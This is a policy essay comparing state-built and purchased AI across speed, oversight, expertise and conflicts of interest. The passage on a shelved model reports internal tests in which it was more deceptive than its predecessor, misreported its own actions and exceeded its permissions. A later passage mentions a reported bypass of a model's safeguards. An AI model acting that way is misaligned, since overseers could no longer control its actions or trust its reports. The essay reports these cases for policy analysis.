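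Lockwood objects that the American government's supercomputing programmes rely heavily on contractors and have succeeded for decades. For example, a contractor called UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, while companies such as IBM and HPE build the computers. But the laboratories are expert customers. Their staff work on the machines for years, know what their scientists need and have no computers of their own to sell. Lockwood is right that expertise can survive outside the civil service, since a contractor can employ the experts, but his example also supports the view that a buyer needs them.

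A ministry that buys access to a chatbot may need only a few AI specialists, who can test it on the ministry's own files. One that commissions a new model needs experts who understand training well enough to recognise a weak plan, and they are nearly as scarce as the people who could train the model themselves.

The US government can lose technical staff quickly. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pushed out more than 20,000 technologists in 2025. The administration also dismantled many technology units, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). In December it announced the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 people for two-year jobs. Even an excellent recruit who negotiates a three-year contract will leave before the contract ends, and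 someone else will have to enforce it.

### Staff on loan from the companies

The Tech Force tries to overcome the pay gap by borrowing people. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) puts salaries at $135,000 to $195,000, and Fortune (2025) at $150,000 to $200,000. More than 20 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Palantir, are taking part. They can lend managers to the government for two years and have agreed to consider the other recruits for jobs afterwards.

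People who resign from a technology company usually lose their unvested shares. Managers on loan to the government keep theirs because they take leave instead of resigning. American law generally forbids outside pay for government work, but the Justice Department approved this arrangement in March 2026. The personnel agency had asked the department to assume that these managers would stay out of any matter affecting their own company.

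Scott Kupor, the head of that agency, told Fortune (2026) that he wants people who have spent their whole careers in companies to work in government for a couple of years and learn something. The government can also learn from them, because someone who has recently worked at a leading developer knows what its engineers worry about and which claims in a sales pitch to doubt.

The conflicts of interest are serious, though. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" there. Ethics lawyers also question how well people whose job is to bring AI into government can keep out of matters affecting their employer.

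When a manager on loan owns shares in their company, the shares are a stronger reason to worry about the manager's advice on regulation than about a single purchase. Suppose the manager has $1 million of unearned shares in a company worth $900 billion. If the company won a $100 million contract, and all of it were profit, the manager's shares would gain only about $110. A regulation that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost the manager $50,000. For purchases, loyalty to colleagues and hope of promotion on returning probably matter more than the shares, and neither would disappear if the manager sold them.

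Britain has accepted $1 million from Meta for a group of AI specialists to spend a year building public-service tools, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* (2026). The specialists work through the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, and their tools will be open-source, so anyone will be able to inspect them. That makes it harder to favour Meta secretly, but a government that depended on such gifts would find it awkward to regulate the company paying for its experts.

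Testing bodies need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than most agencies because their findings can embarrass a developer or its rivals. Selling their shares, as Hogarth did, is a better approach for testers than promising to stay out of certain decisions, because a tester who avoided every matter affecting a leading developer would have little left to do. CAISI requires its researchers to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Testers who leave for an AI company also pose a risk, because they know how the government searches for dangerous abilities and could help the company make its models safer or merely pass the tests.

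## Which route is faster?

Buying is much faster than building when a company already sells what the government needs. The US Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after OpenAI agreed on a price with the federal government. Building the supercomputer behind Apertus, the Swiss national model, took more than three years. But a government that wants a model on a classified network may wait most of a year, and the best models improve a lot in that time.

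### How long building takes

Before a state can train a model, it has to find the money, buy and install a computer, and hire a team. Some of these steps can overlap, but the computer usually takes longest.

Britain was fairly quick to build its Isambard-AI supercomputer. In the March 2023 Budget, the government promised about £900 million for public computing. It chose Bristol as the site that September, and in November it announced £225 million for the machine and named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the supplier. The company put the machine in a prefabricated data centre, which avoided the wait for a conventional building. A first batch of 168 chips was running by spring 2024, so some researchers could start early, and the full machine opened in July 2025.

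Switzerland announced its Alps supercomputer in April 2021 and expected to have it running in 2023, but didn't inaugurate it until September 2024. The Apertus language model followed a year later, 53 months after the announcement. That figure overstates the time needed to build a model, because the Swiss ordered Alps for science in general, before ChatGPT existed. Their national AI programme began in December 2023, 21 months before Apertus came out.

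Singapore had its first two small models about a year after deciding to build them, largely because it rented chips from Amazon instead of buying a supercomputer. Training the larger one took only 22 days.

Private companies can install hardware far faster than any of these governments. xAI says that in 2024 it built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. That is about twenty times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. xAI used an existing factory building and ran gas turbines before it had air permits for them, which a government would find hard to justify. But most of the delay in public projects comes from budgets, tenders and planning, so a state could avoid some of it by renting hardware.

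A testing body can start work before a supercomputer is built. In April 2023, Britain funded the taskforce that became AISI, and AISI published its first test results, on five models, in May 2024.

### How long buying takes

A government can buy through a tender, where it publishes its requirements and compares bids, or by direct award, where it picks a supplier without a competition. Tenders often take months. American agencies can avoid much of that delay by ordering from a list of suppliers the General Services Administration has already vetted. The agency added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the list in August 2025.

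The system then needs security accreditation, in which an official reviews how it handles data and formally accepts the risk of running it. For cloud services sold to American agencies, this commonly took a year or more until the government began speeding it up in 2025.

Getting a model onto a classified network is even harder. These networks have no connection to the internet, so the supplier has to put a copy of the model on machines inside the network and use cleared staff to maintain it. Microsoft spent about 18 months preparing a version of GPT-4 for an American top-secret cloud, and the model went live there in May 2024. GPT-4o was released to the public that month and received approval for top-secret work in January 2025.

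| Case | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (computer only) | Budget, March 2023 | Full service, July 2025 | 28 |
| Alps (computer only) | Announcement, April 2021 | Inauguration, September 2024 | 41 |
| Apertus | Start of national AI programme, December 2023 | Release, September 2025 | 21 |
| First SEA-LION models | Decision, late 2022 | Release, late 2023 | About 12 |
| AISI's first test results | Funding, April 2023 | Publication, May 2024 | 13 |
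| ChatGPT at the US health department | Price agreement, August 2025 | Staff access, September 2025 | 1 |
| Google's Gemini at the Pentagon, unclassified | Contract, July 2025 | Staff access, December 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-4o for top-secret work | Public release, May 2024 | Approval, January 2025 | 8 |

Buying was faster than building in these cases. Purchases took one to eight months, and building projects took one to three and a half years. The cases are timed from different starting points, so small differences between them mean little.

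Lu and colleagues suggest that a government can do both, buying a model first for quick deployment while investing in the people and machines to build its own later. This is sensible in theory, but the government may stop funding that investment once the purchased model works well enough.

### The lead changes every seven weeks

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. By June 2026, the top model had changed 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

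At that rate, the lead would change about 15 times during a two-year contract. If a government spends six months choosing the best model, another will probably have passed it by the time officials sign. The government should therefore buy the right to use a supplier's current models throughout the contract, rather than one named model.

A model can still be useful after it loses the lead. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April, but an office that uses either to summarise letters might not notice the difference. The rate at which the best score rises is more useful for planning, and Epoch AI estimates it at 14 points a year since September 2024.

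An intelligence agency that waits eight months for a closed model to be accredited therefore ends up about 9 points behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The agency is therefore about as far behind as someone who downloads the best open-weight model on the day it comes out. It would have to accredit an open-weight model too, but it could start without waiting for a supplier. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which may rule them out for intelligence work.

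### What does a two-year build deliver?

The gap between a new public model and the frontier on release day is roughly

G = g + vT

where g is how far the team's design falls short of the frontier when the team settles it, v is how fast the frontier rises, and T is the number of years from then until release. With v = 14 and T = 2, even a team that began with a design as good as anyone's would finish 28 points behind.

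Suppose a government had started a two-year project in September 2024 to match o1-mini, which scored 136.6 and was among the best reasoning models at the time. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.6, for free. The margins of error overlap slightly, but even if the project had finished on schedule, the government would have built a model no better than one it could have downloaded a year earlier.

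Getting a supercomputer may take two years, but a sensible team would wait until shortly before training to settle the model's design. If it settles the design six months before release, the frontier moves only 7 points in the meantime. The chips still age, however. When Isambard-AI opened with the type of chip Britain had ordered in 2023, Nvidia was already selling the next generation.

The shortfall g is the harder part to reduce. A public team has to rely mostly on published methods, which are closer to those behind open-weight models than to what the leading companies use internally. If the team therefore starts 8 points behind, a six-month project finishes 15 points behind, which is about 13 months of progress at the current pace. A two-year project finishes 36 points behind, or about two and a half years.

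These figures assume the team has enough chips and makes no serious mistakes. They also compare general ability, so a model built for Khmer or Swiss law could score 15 points lower and still be the best available for that purpose.

### Capability debt

Each year a government goes without practice at building AI makes a later project slower. This is a drawback of buying now and starting to build only when necessary, which a government might prefer given how long building takes.

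Lu and colleagues describe one way this happens. Early in the process, a team has to choose the model's architecture, how much text it can handle at once, how precisely the chips store numbers, and much else. Teams mostly learn the answers from earlier models rather than by analysis, so a team without earlier models faces what Lu and colleagues call a "design tax".

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is an example. One designed mainly for English may cut a Khmer word into many fragments, which makes Khmer text slower and more expensive to process. By the time users complain, the model has already learned to read text in those fragments, and replacing the tokenizer requires a lot of retraining. A team that has made this mistake on a small model will know to avoid it when building a large one.

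A rough calculation shows when the option that a small early project provides is worth its price. Suppose the project costs $10 million a year for three years, there is a 10% chance that the government then urgently needs its own model, and the experience gained would let it build one 12 months sooner. The project saves 1.2 months on average for $30 million, so it is worth funding if each month of delay in such an emergency would cost the country more than $25 million, which is a low threshold for a real emergency. If the chance is only 1%, the threshold rises to $250 million a month, which is harder to justify.

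There are good reasons, however, to give less weight to the experience a country misses by starting late. Training methods change quickly, so experience from 2023 is worth less in 2026. A latecomer can also read what earlier teams published and use tools they didn't have. And a country that starts early can lose the expertise it paid to develop if its engineers leave for private companies.

Singapore's experience supports a modest version of the argument. Training two small models probably helped its team decide early and confidently not to train large ones from scratch.

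### The Manhattan Project

People who think a state can build quickly usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs. It tested a bomb in July 1945, 34 months after the army officer Leslie Groves took charge of it.

The US government used powers that only a government has to speed up the Manhattan Project. It took land for three secret sites and gave the project priority access to scarce materials. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to make wire for electromagnets. The government also funded several methods of making bomb material in parallel, because nobody knew which would work. Spending peaked at about 0.4% of the country's economic output. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion a year, more than twice what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026.

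But companies and universities did much of the work under contract. DuPont, a chemical company, designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Its engineers insisted on room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists had asked for. When the first large reactor started up in September 1944, it soon shut down because one of its waste products was absorbing neutrons. Fuel in the extra tubes provided enough power to overcome this, and without them the project might have lost many months. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs. Groves had planned to bring these scientists into the army, but several he needed refused to join, so the university employed them.

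The Manhattan Project is therefore a precedent for government-owned laboratories run by contractors, but a poor one for having civil servants do the work. The best-known proposal to repeat it also relied on contractors. In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their orders priority.

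Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project. It calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the whole bomb project and understood the science involved. The government was in charge, but the article leaves out how much of the work private organisations did. The government also had no successful private industry to disrupt in 1942, because no company sold reactors. A state AI project would have to take engineers and chips from companies already at the frontier, which might slow those companies down for months before the project produced anything.

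The bomb project also had a fixed goal, which it met once a bomb exploded, even if another country built a better one later. An AI project of the same length would have to aim about 40 points above the best model available when it began, and a competitor would probably surpass its model within weeks of release.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people facing uncertainty tend to reach for historical stories with reassuring endings. The Manhattan Project fits this pattern because it succeeded. People who cite it as evidence that states build quickly rarely mention Germany's wartime nuclear programme, which did not produce a bomb.

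Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, questions whether speed is the right goal. The Pentagon requires nuclear weapons to be kept safe, secure and under control, a standard it calls surety. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their products quickly and widely. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers, if necessary by delaying the release of more capable models. Her argument about surety is persuasive, but it applies more to how companies sell AI than to state projects, since a state laboratory with no customers could keep its model locked up.

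The 34 months also leave out the time before the government committed. In August 1939, three years before Groves took over, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. A government that hesitated that long over AI would start 42 points further behind.

Forecasters have the same worry. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a project led by the American government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their average was 34%, assuming that somebody in the country builds one by 2035. They gave only 4% to a government laboratory building it itself, compared with 14% for a government-led consortium and 9% for a single contractor. One reason for doubt was that AI may advance too fast, and with too few dramatic moments, for the government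 to act in time. The estimates are very rough, with an average range of 11% to 61%, and three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's estimates.

### When the supplier is late

A government that contracts a lab can get a finished model quickly, but has no control over when the next one arrives. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its permissions. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

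Any agency that had planned an autumn project around this model had at most a few weeks' notice. It could keep using the previous model or switch to another company's, so it probably lost a few months and some planning work. A state laboratory that found the same faults in its only new model would have nothing else to offer, and ministers who had promised a launch date might press it to release the model anyway.

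The agency also avoided getting a model that acts without permission and then misreports what it did. That would have been worse than a delay, because such a model would be dangerous in a benefits office, let alone on a military network. A buyer can protect itself fairly easily by planning only around models already on sale and treating anything better as a bonus.

A second supplier wouldn't help if the whole industry slowed down. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that misbehaving agents could cause such a slowdown, and OpenAI has also paused some training of its most capable models. A general slowdown would delay every buyer's next model, but it would make building more attractive. If the frontier rose by 7 points a year instead of 14, it would advance 14 points during a two-year build instead of 28.

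## Who can see, question and stop the work?

A minister can shut down a public AI project in a day, and MPs, auditors and journalists have legal ways to find out what it was doing. If a company does the work under contract, the government can cancel the contract, but the company can usually go on developing the same model for other customers. Secrecy weakens oversight in both cases. Governments usually justify it on national security grounds, and companies also cite trade secrets.

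### When the government does the work itself

In Britain, civil servants answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament. AISI's staff are civil servants, so a minister can redirect or end their work. Ministers have already used this power on AI projects, though over money rather than safety. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped its predecessor's plans to spend £1.3 billion on public computing, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh machine the following June.

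A parliamentary select committee can question witnesses and publish what it finds, but it can't order a department to do anything. Civil servants who appear before one speak for their minister, so MPs may never hear what an AISI researcher privately thinks of a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from AI developers and their former employees, and its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Developers told the committee they wouldn't release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

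The National Audit Office checks how departments spend their money, and the Public Accounts Committee then questions the senior officials responsible. In March 2025 the committee reported that departments had published only 33 entries in a register meant to tell the public where they use algorithms. Auditors examine whether a department spent its money well but not whether its policy was wise, so they might find that a state laboratory had bought its chips at a good price without asking whether it should be training the model.

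Anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used it to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' own analysis of a machine-learning system that flags possible benefit fraud. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the system picked out people of some ages and nationalities more often than others.

These checks weaken as the work gets closer to national security. The Act exempts any information that came from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and officials don't have to weigh the public interest before refusing to release it. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, so some of its most important findings probably fall under this exemption. If a government put a frontier laboratory inside an intelligence agency, the job of questioning it would pass to a committee that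 meets mostly in private, and the prime minister can censor that committee's reports.

Parliament can also exempt a whole body from freedom of information law, as it did in 2022 for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. A government in a hurry to build a frontier model could cite that precedent, and the public would then know little about a very powerful state-built system.

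### When a company does it

When a government contracts a private lab, its rights depend mostly on the contract. It can demand test results, incident reports or access to the lab's engineers only if the contract or a law provides for it. Even clear terms can lead to a dispute, as they did between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose case is now before the courts.

Standard American contract terms let government auditors examine a contractor's records of transactions under the contract. That access is more useful for checking invoices than for finding out how a developer trained a model it sells to all its customers. In January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of Project Maven, the military's programme for analysing drone footage and other images with AI. The evaluation examined how well officials had monitored the contracts, but a well-monitored contract can still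 produce an algorithm that misidentifies objects.

Some rival companies can challenge a purchase in court. Percipient.ai, which makes image-analysis software, sued the American government because it believed an intelligence agency's contractor was developing something that Percipient already sold. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that only actual or prospective bidders for the contract could bring such a case, and Percipient hadn't bid for it. A citizen who thinks the agency has bought an unsafe model has even less chance of using this procedure.

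Citizens have had more success challenging how a public body uses what it bought. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, partly because the force had never properly checked the software for racial or sex bias. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the force, because the legal duty to consider equality was the force's own. British public bodies therefore have good reason to demand such details before they sign a contract.

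Much about government contracts still stays secret. When NHS England published its £330 million contract with Palantir for a data platform in 2023, it blacked out 417 of the 586 pages, according to the campaign group Good Law Project. In America, a 2019 Supreme Court decision made it easier for agencies to withhold commercial information by no longer requiring them to show that its release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Agencies could probably withhold an AI developer's unpublished safety tests on this basis. For a classified contract, officials can claim both commercial and security exemptions.

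American agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience if they pay the costs the contractor has already incurred. But this stops only the government's own use of a model. Stopping everyone else's use takes a different power, and it isn't clear who has it. In June 2026 the American government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its public model Fable 5, because officials believed that someone had found a way round the safeguards. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision together. Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions, but the government gave no evidence, so nobody outside could judge whether the decision was right.

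### Work the American government may not contract out

American agencies may not contract out "inherently governmental" functions, which a 1998 law defines as those "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. In 2011 the White House's procurement office explained how to identify such functions.

Some functions belong to government because they use the state's sovereign powers, such as commanding troops or prosecuting criminals. Others belong to government because of the discretion they involve. Contractors may collect facts, analyse them and recommend what to do, but an official must meaningfully review any choice that would commit the government to a course of action.

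Under these tests, a company may attack a model's safeguards for the government and write up the results, but it may not decide that a ministry can deploy the model or that a developer must delay a release. An official who can't judge the contractor's report has little choice but to follow it, so the contractor in effect makes the decision that the official signs. An agency that contracts out all its testing could therefore break the rule without transferring any formal power, which is another reason for a buyer to employ some experts.

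Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That may be true of today's testing organisations, but contractors' staff at America's nuclear weapons laboratories have held high clearances for decades, so a government could grant them to outside testers too.

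Military targeting is a harder case. The decision to use force clearly belongs to the government, and an officer makes it. The rule permits companies to supply software that finds possible targets because the software only makes suggestions. But how much the officer really decides depends partly on the time available for each decision. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, with about 20 people doing work that had once taken about 2,000. If those 20 shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

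At that speed, much of the discretion belongs to whoever decided beforehand which objects the software looks for and how confident it must be before it flags one. If a contractor's engineers decided this and no officer reviewed their choices, the contractor would be doing part of the government's job. But if civil servants had written the software, the officer would still have only 72 seconds. The rule is about who employs the people, so it offers little protection when software replaces their judgement.

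### Should the same body build and oversee?

In 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to run America's nuclear programme. In 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors and gave the Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting the new industry and regulating its safety.

The conflict affected the Commission's research. By the late 1960s, one division ran both reactor safety research and development of the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes. The division's head, Milton Shaw, gave the breeder priority, and safety researchers complained that their work suffered. In 1972 the Commission held hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from saying so.

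Congress was slow to act, partly because its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was also an enthusiastic promoter of nuclear power. In October 1974, Congress voted to abolish the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development and weapons. The split helped, but after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator.

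AISI has no such conflict at present, because it neither regulates developers nor sells a model. Training its own frontier model would create one. AISI would be setting tests that its own model had to pass, and the ministers who had funded the model would want it to do well. Developers would also have a good reason to stop showing AISI their unreleased models, which they do now partly because it isn't a competitor.

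Cost overruns could do as much damage as bias. If a final training run, estimated earlier at $730 million, went 10% over budget, the extra $73 million would equal most of what AISI now spends in a year. A director who had to find that money would be in Shaw's position, able to take it from the safety programme to finish a prestigious project.

A testing body can still train models for experiments. AISI already retrains open-weight models, as it did in its study of persuasion, and nobody's career depends on those models succeeding. A conflict of interest arises when the state intends to use a model or boast about it.

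The Commons committee wants to separate the jobs further, with ministers deciding which risks are acceptable, AISI supplying the technical evidence and a new regulator enforcing the limits. Developers may tell AISI things that they would hide from a body able to fine them, so the separation could protect AISI's access. But a regulator without its own engineers would be unable to check AISI's evidence. Congress anticipated this problem in 1974 and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office.

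### Does a state developer concentrate power?

A government needs large numbers of people to run the police, the army and the tax system, and those people can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. It would need fewer of them if AI agents did the work. If the government also owned the model, a president could order a state laboratory to remove the model's limits on, say, spying on political opponents, and only a few people with security clearance would know. A private developer can publicly refuse such an order and challenge it in court, which is a serious argument for leaving frontier training to companies.

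Adam Thierer objects to government control on broader grounds in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the free-market R Street Institute. He treats nationalising AI firms and buying shares in them as versions of the same mistake. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work through constant competition between firms, and that political judgement replaces this competition once the government owns part of the industry, because officials then have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He also fears for free speech. He would deal with AI's dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

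His argument is strongest against share purchases, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it delayed one of OpenAI's models, so it would have a direct financial interest on top of the conflict the Atomic Energy Commission had. The argument is weaker against a public laboratory that works alongside private ones, since companies could still compete with it. They could fairly complain, though, if the state gave its laboratory first claim on scarce chips.

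In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, the Vanderbilt paper that Lockwood criticised, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that dependence on a few companies also concentrates power. Their main example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Musk has acknowledged withholding the service to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. An AI supplier could do the same over a political disagreement. A government-owned model would provide an alternative, and even the possibility of using it might make suppliers more accommodating.

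Sitaraman and Pascal also expect public AI to get more scrutiny from Congress, the courts and the press than private AI does. They admit that the American government has a poor record, including surveillance of civil rights leaders and bulk data collection, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. But they also argue that officials should be the first to handle any superintelligent system, and that they would most likely do so in a closed, classified facility. Such a facility might contain the system, but it would also keep out the press and most of Congress, which weakens their claim about scrutiny.

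A secret government programme may be stopped only after someone breaks the law to expose it, as happened with the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The programme ran for years with the approval of a secret court and the knowledge of some members of Congress, but the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. An appeals court then found it unlawful, and Congress ended it in 2015.

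Neither side has shown that its preferred owner is safe. A state that relies on one secret laboratory or one indispensable supplier gives a few people a great deal of power. A government with several suppliers, and with testers who can talk to legislators, is less exposed to this risk. This favours contracting private labs, provided the government can switch suppliers and its testers can get access.

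### What can testers and regulators compel?

AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or publish a test result. Its access to models also depends on the goodwill of the US government. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

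On the same day, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government then tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A British inspector would have trouble enforcing such a power in California, but a developer that wants British customers might comply anyway, especially if the government could restrict its sales. In mid-November the Commons committee still listed the lack of legal access to models among the ten gaps it had identified.

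The main American addition is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
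- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The outside auditor is the most useful of these, because developers have mostly assessed their own safety. But the government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor. The findings go to the company's own board, so Congress and the public may never see them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. It might have some indirect legal effect, since American consumer law forbids deceptive claims and a company that falsely advertised its compliance could be liable.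 (Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to host embedded evaluators.)

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027, in the November 2026 elections, but no law on frontier AI has followed yet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many plans and bills. The bills differ most in what they would let the government stop.

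| Proposal | What outsiders could see | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Independent audits and incident reports | The commerce secretary, by emergency order, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The National Security Agency would see models and training information before release | The agency, by making recommendations that the developer must generally follow before release |
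| ROOT CAUSE Act (November 2026) | A federal board would investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI | Nobody |

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. It would fill the gap that the Fable 5 episode exposed, because a named official would have to make a finding. The American AI Security Act would give the agency 30 days for a review, with a possible 30 more, and let the developer go ahead if the government missed the deadline. This is a weakness, because a government that underfunded its testers would approve models by default. The investigations board described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* could only recommend changes.

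Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto any of these bills. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, explains that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks money for CAISI has a better chance, because Congress could attach it to a budget or defence bill that a president would find hard to veto. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Republicans have proposed giving the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current funding, and hope to pass their bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

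Congressional committees can hold hearings without the president's approval. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. The law firm WilmerHale, in its briefing for companies *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects them to ask how leadership and staff changes have affected CAISI's independence, and how the Pentagon's relationships with AI developers have influenced what it buys. The committees can also compel the developers' executives to testify under oath.

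## Whose safety priorities survive, the contractor's or the government's?

Anthropic still refuses to let the American military use its models for two purposes, and the Pentagon has turned to other suppliers. Anthropic's safety priorities have survived inside the company, but they don't limit what the military does with the AI it buys elsewhere. Public testing bodies are in a weaker position, because they can't leave one government and work for another. Britain and the United States both changed the names and remits of their AI safety institutes in 2025, and the staff had no power to stop the changes.

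### Four ways to displace a contractor's priorities

A government customer can displace a developer's safety priorities through contract terms, legal and regulatory pressure, the developer's dependence on government money, or the choice of a more compliant rival.

A contractor's dependence on government revenue is the hardest form of pressure to detect. Palantir earned about 55% of its revenue from governments in 2024, so its managers know how much a dispute with those customers would cost, even if no official threatens them. A small company that tested models for a single ministry would be even more exposed. It might soften its own safety policy without being asked, leaving no order for a journalist or an auditor to find.

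Contract terms leave more evidence of whose priorities survive. Developers publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models. A government can insist on a contract that overrides the policy, for example by permitting any lawful use. The policy stays on the developer's website and still binds its other customers.

A government can choose a more compliant rival without any company changing its mind, but companies do notice who wins the contracts. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. It then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its policy a year earlier. By July 2025 both companies had Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.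 The timing is consistent with the government's priorities displacing the companies' own, but a company can also sincerely decide that it ought to help a democracy defend itself.

Legal and regulatory pressure relies on powers that an ordinary customer doesn't have. A government can bar a company from all public work, tell other companies not to deal with it, investigate it, or order it to supply what it doesn't want to sell. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved all four kinds of pressure, but mostly the legal and regulatory kind.

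### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

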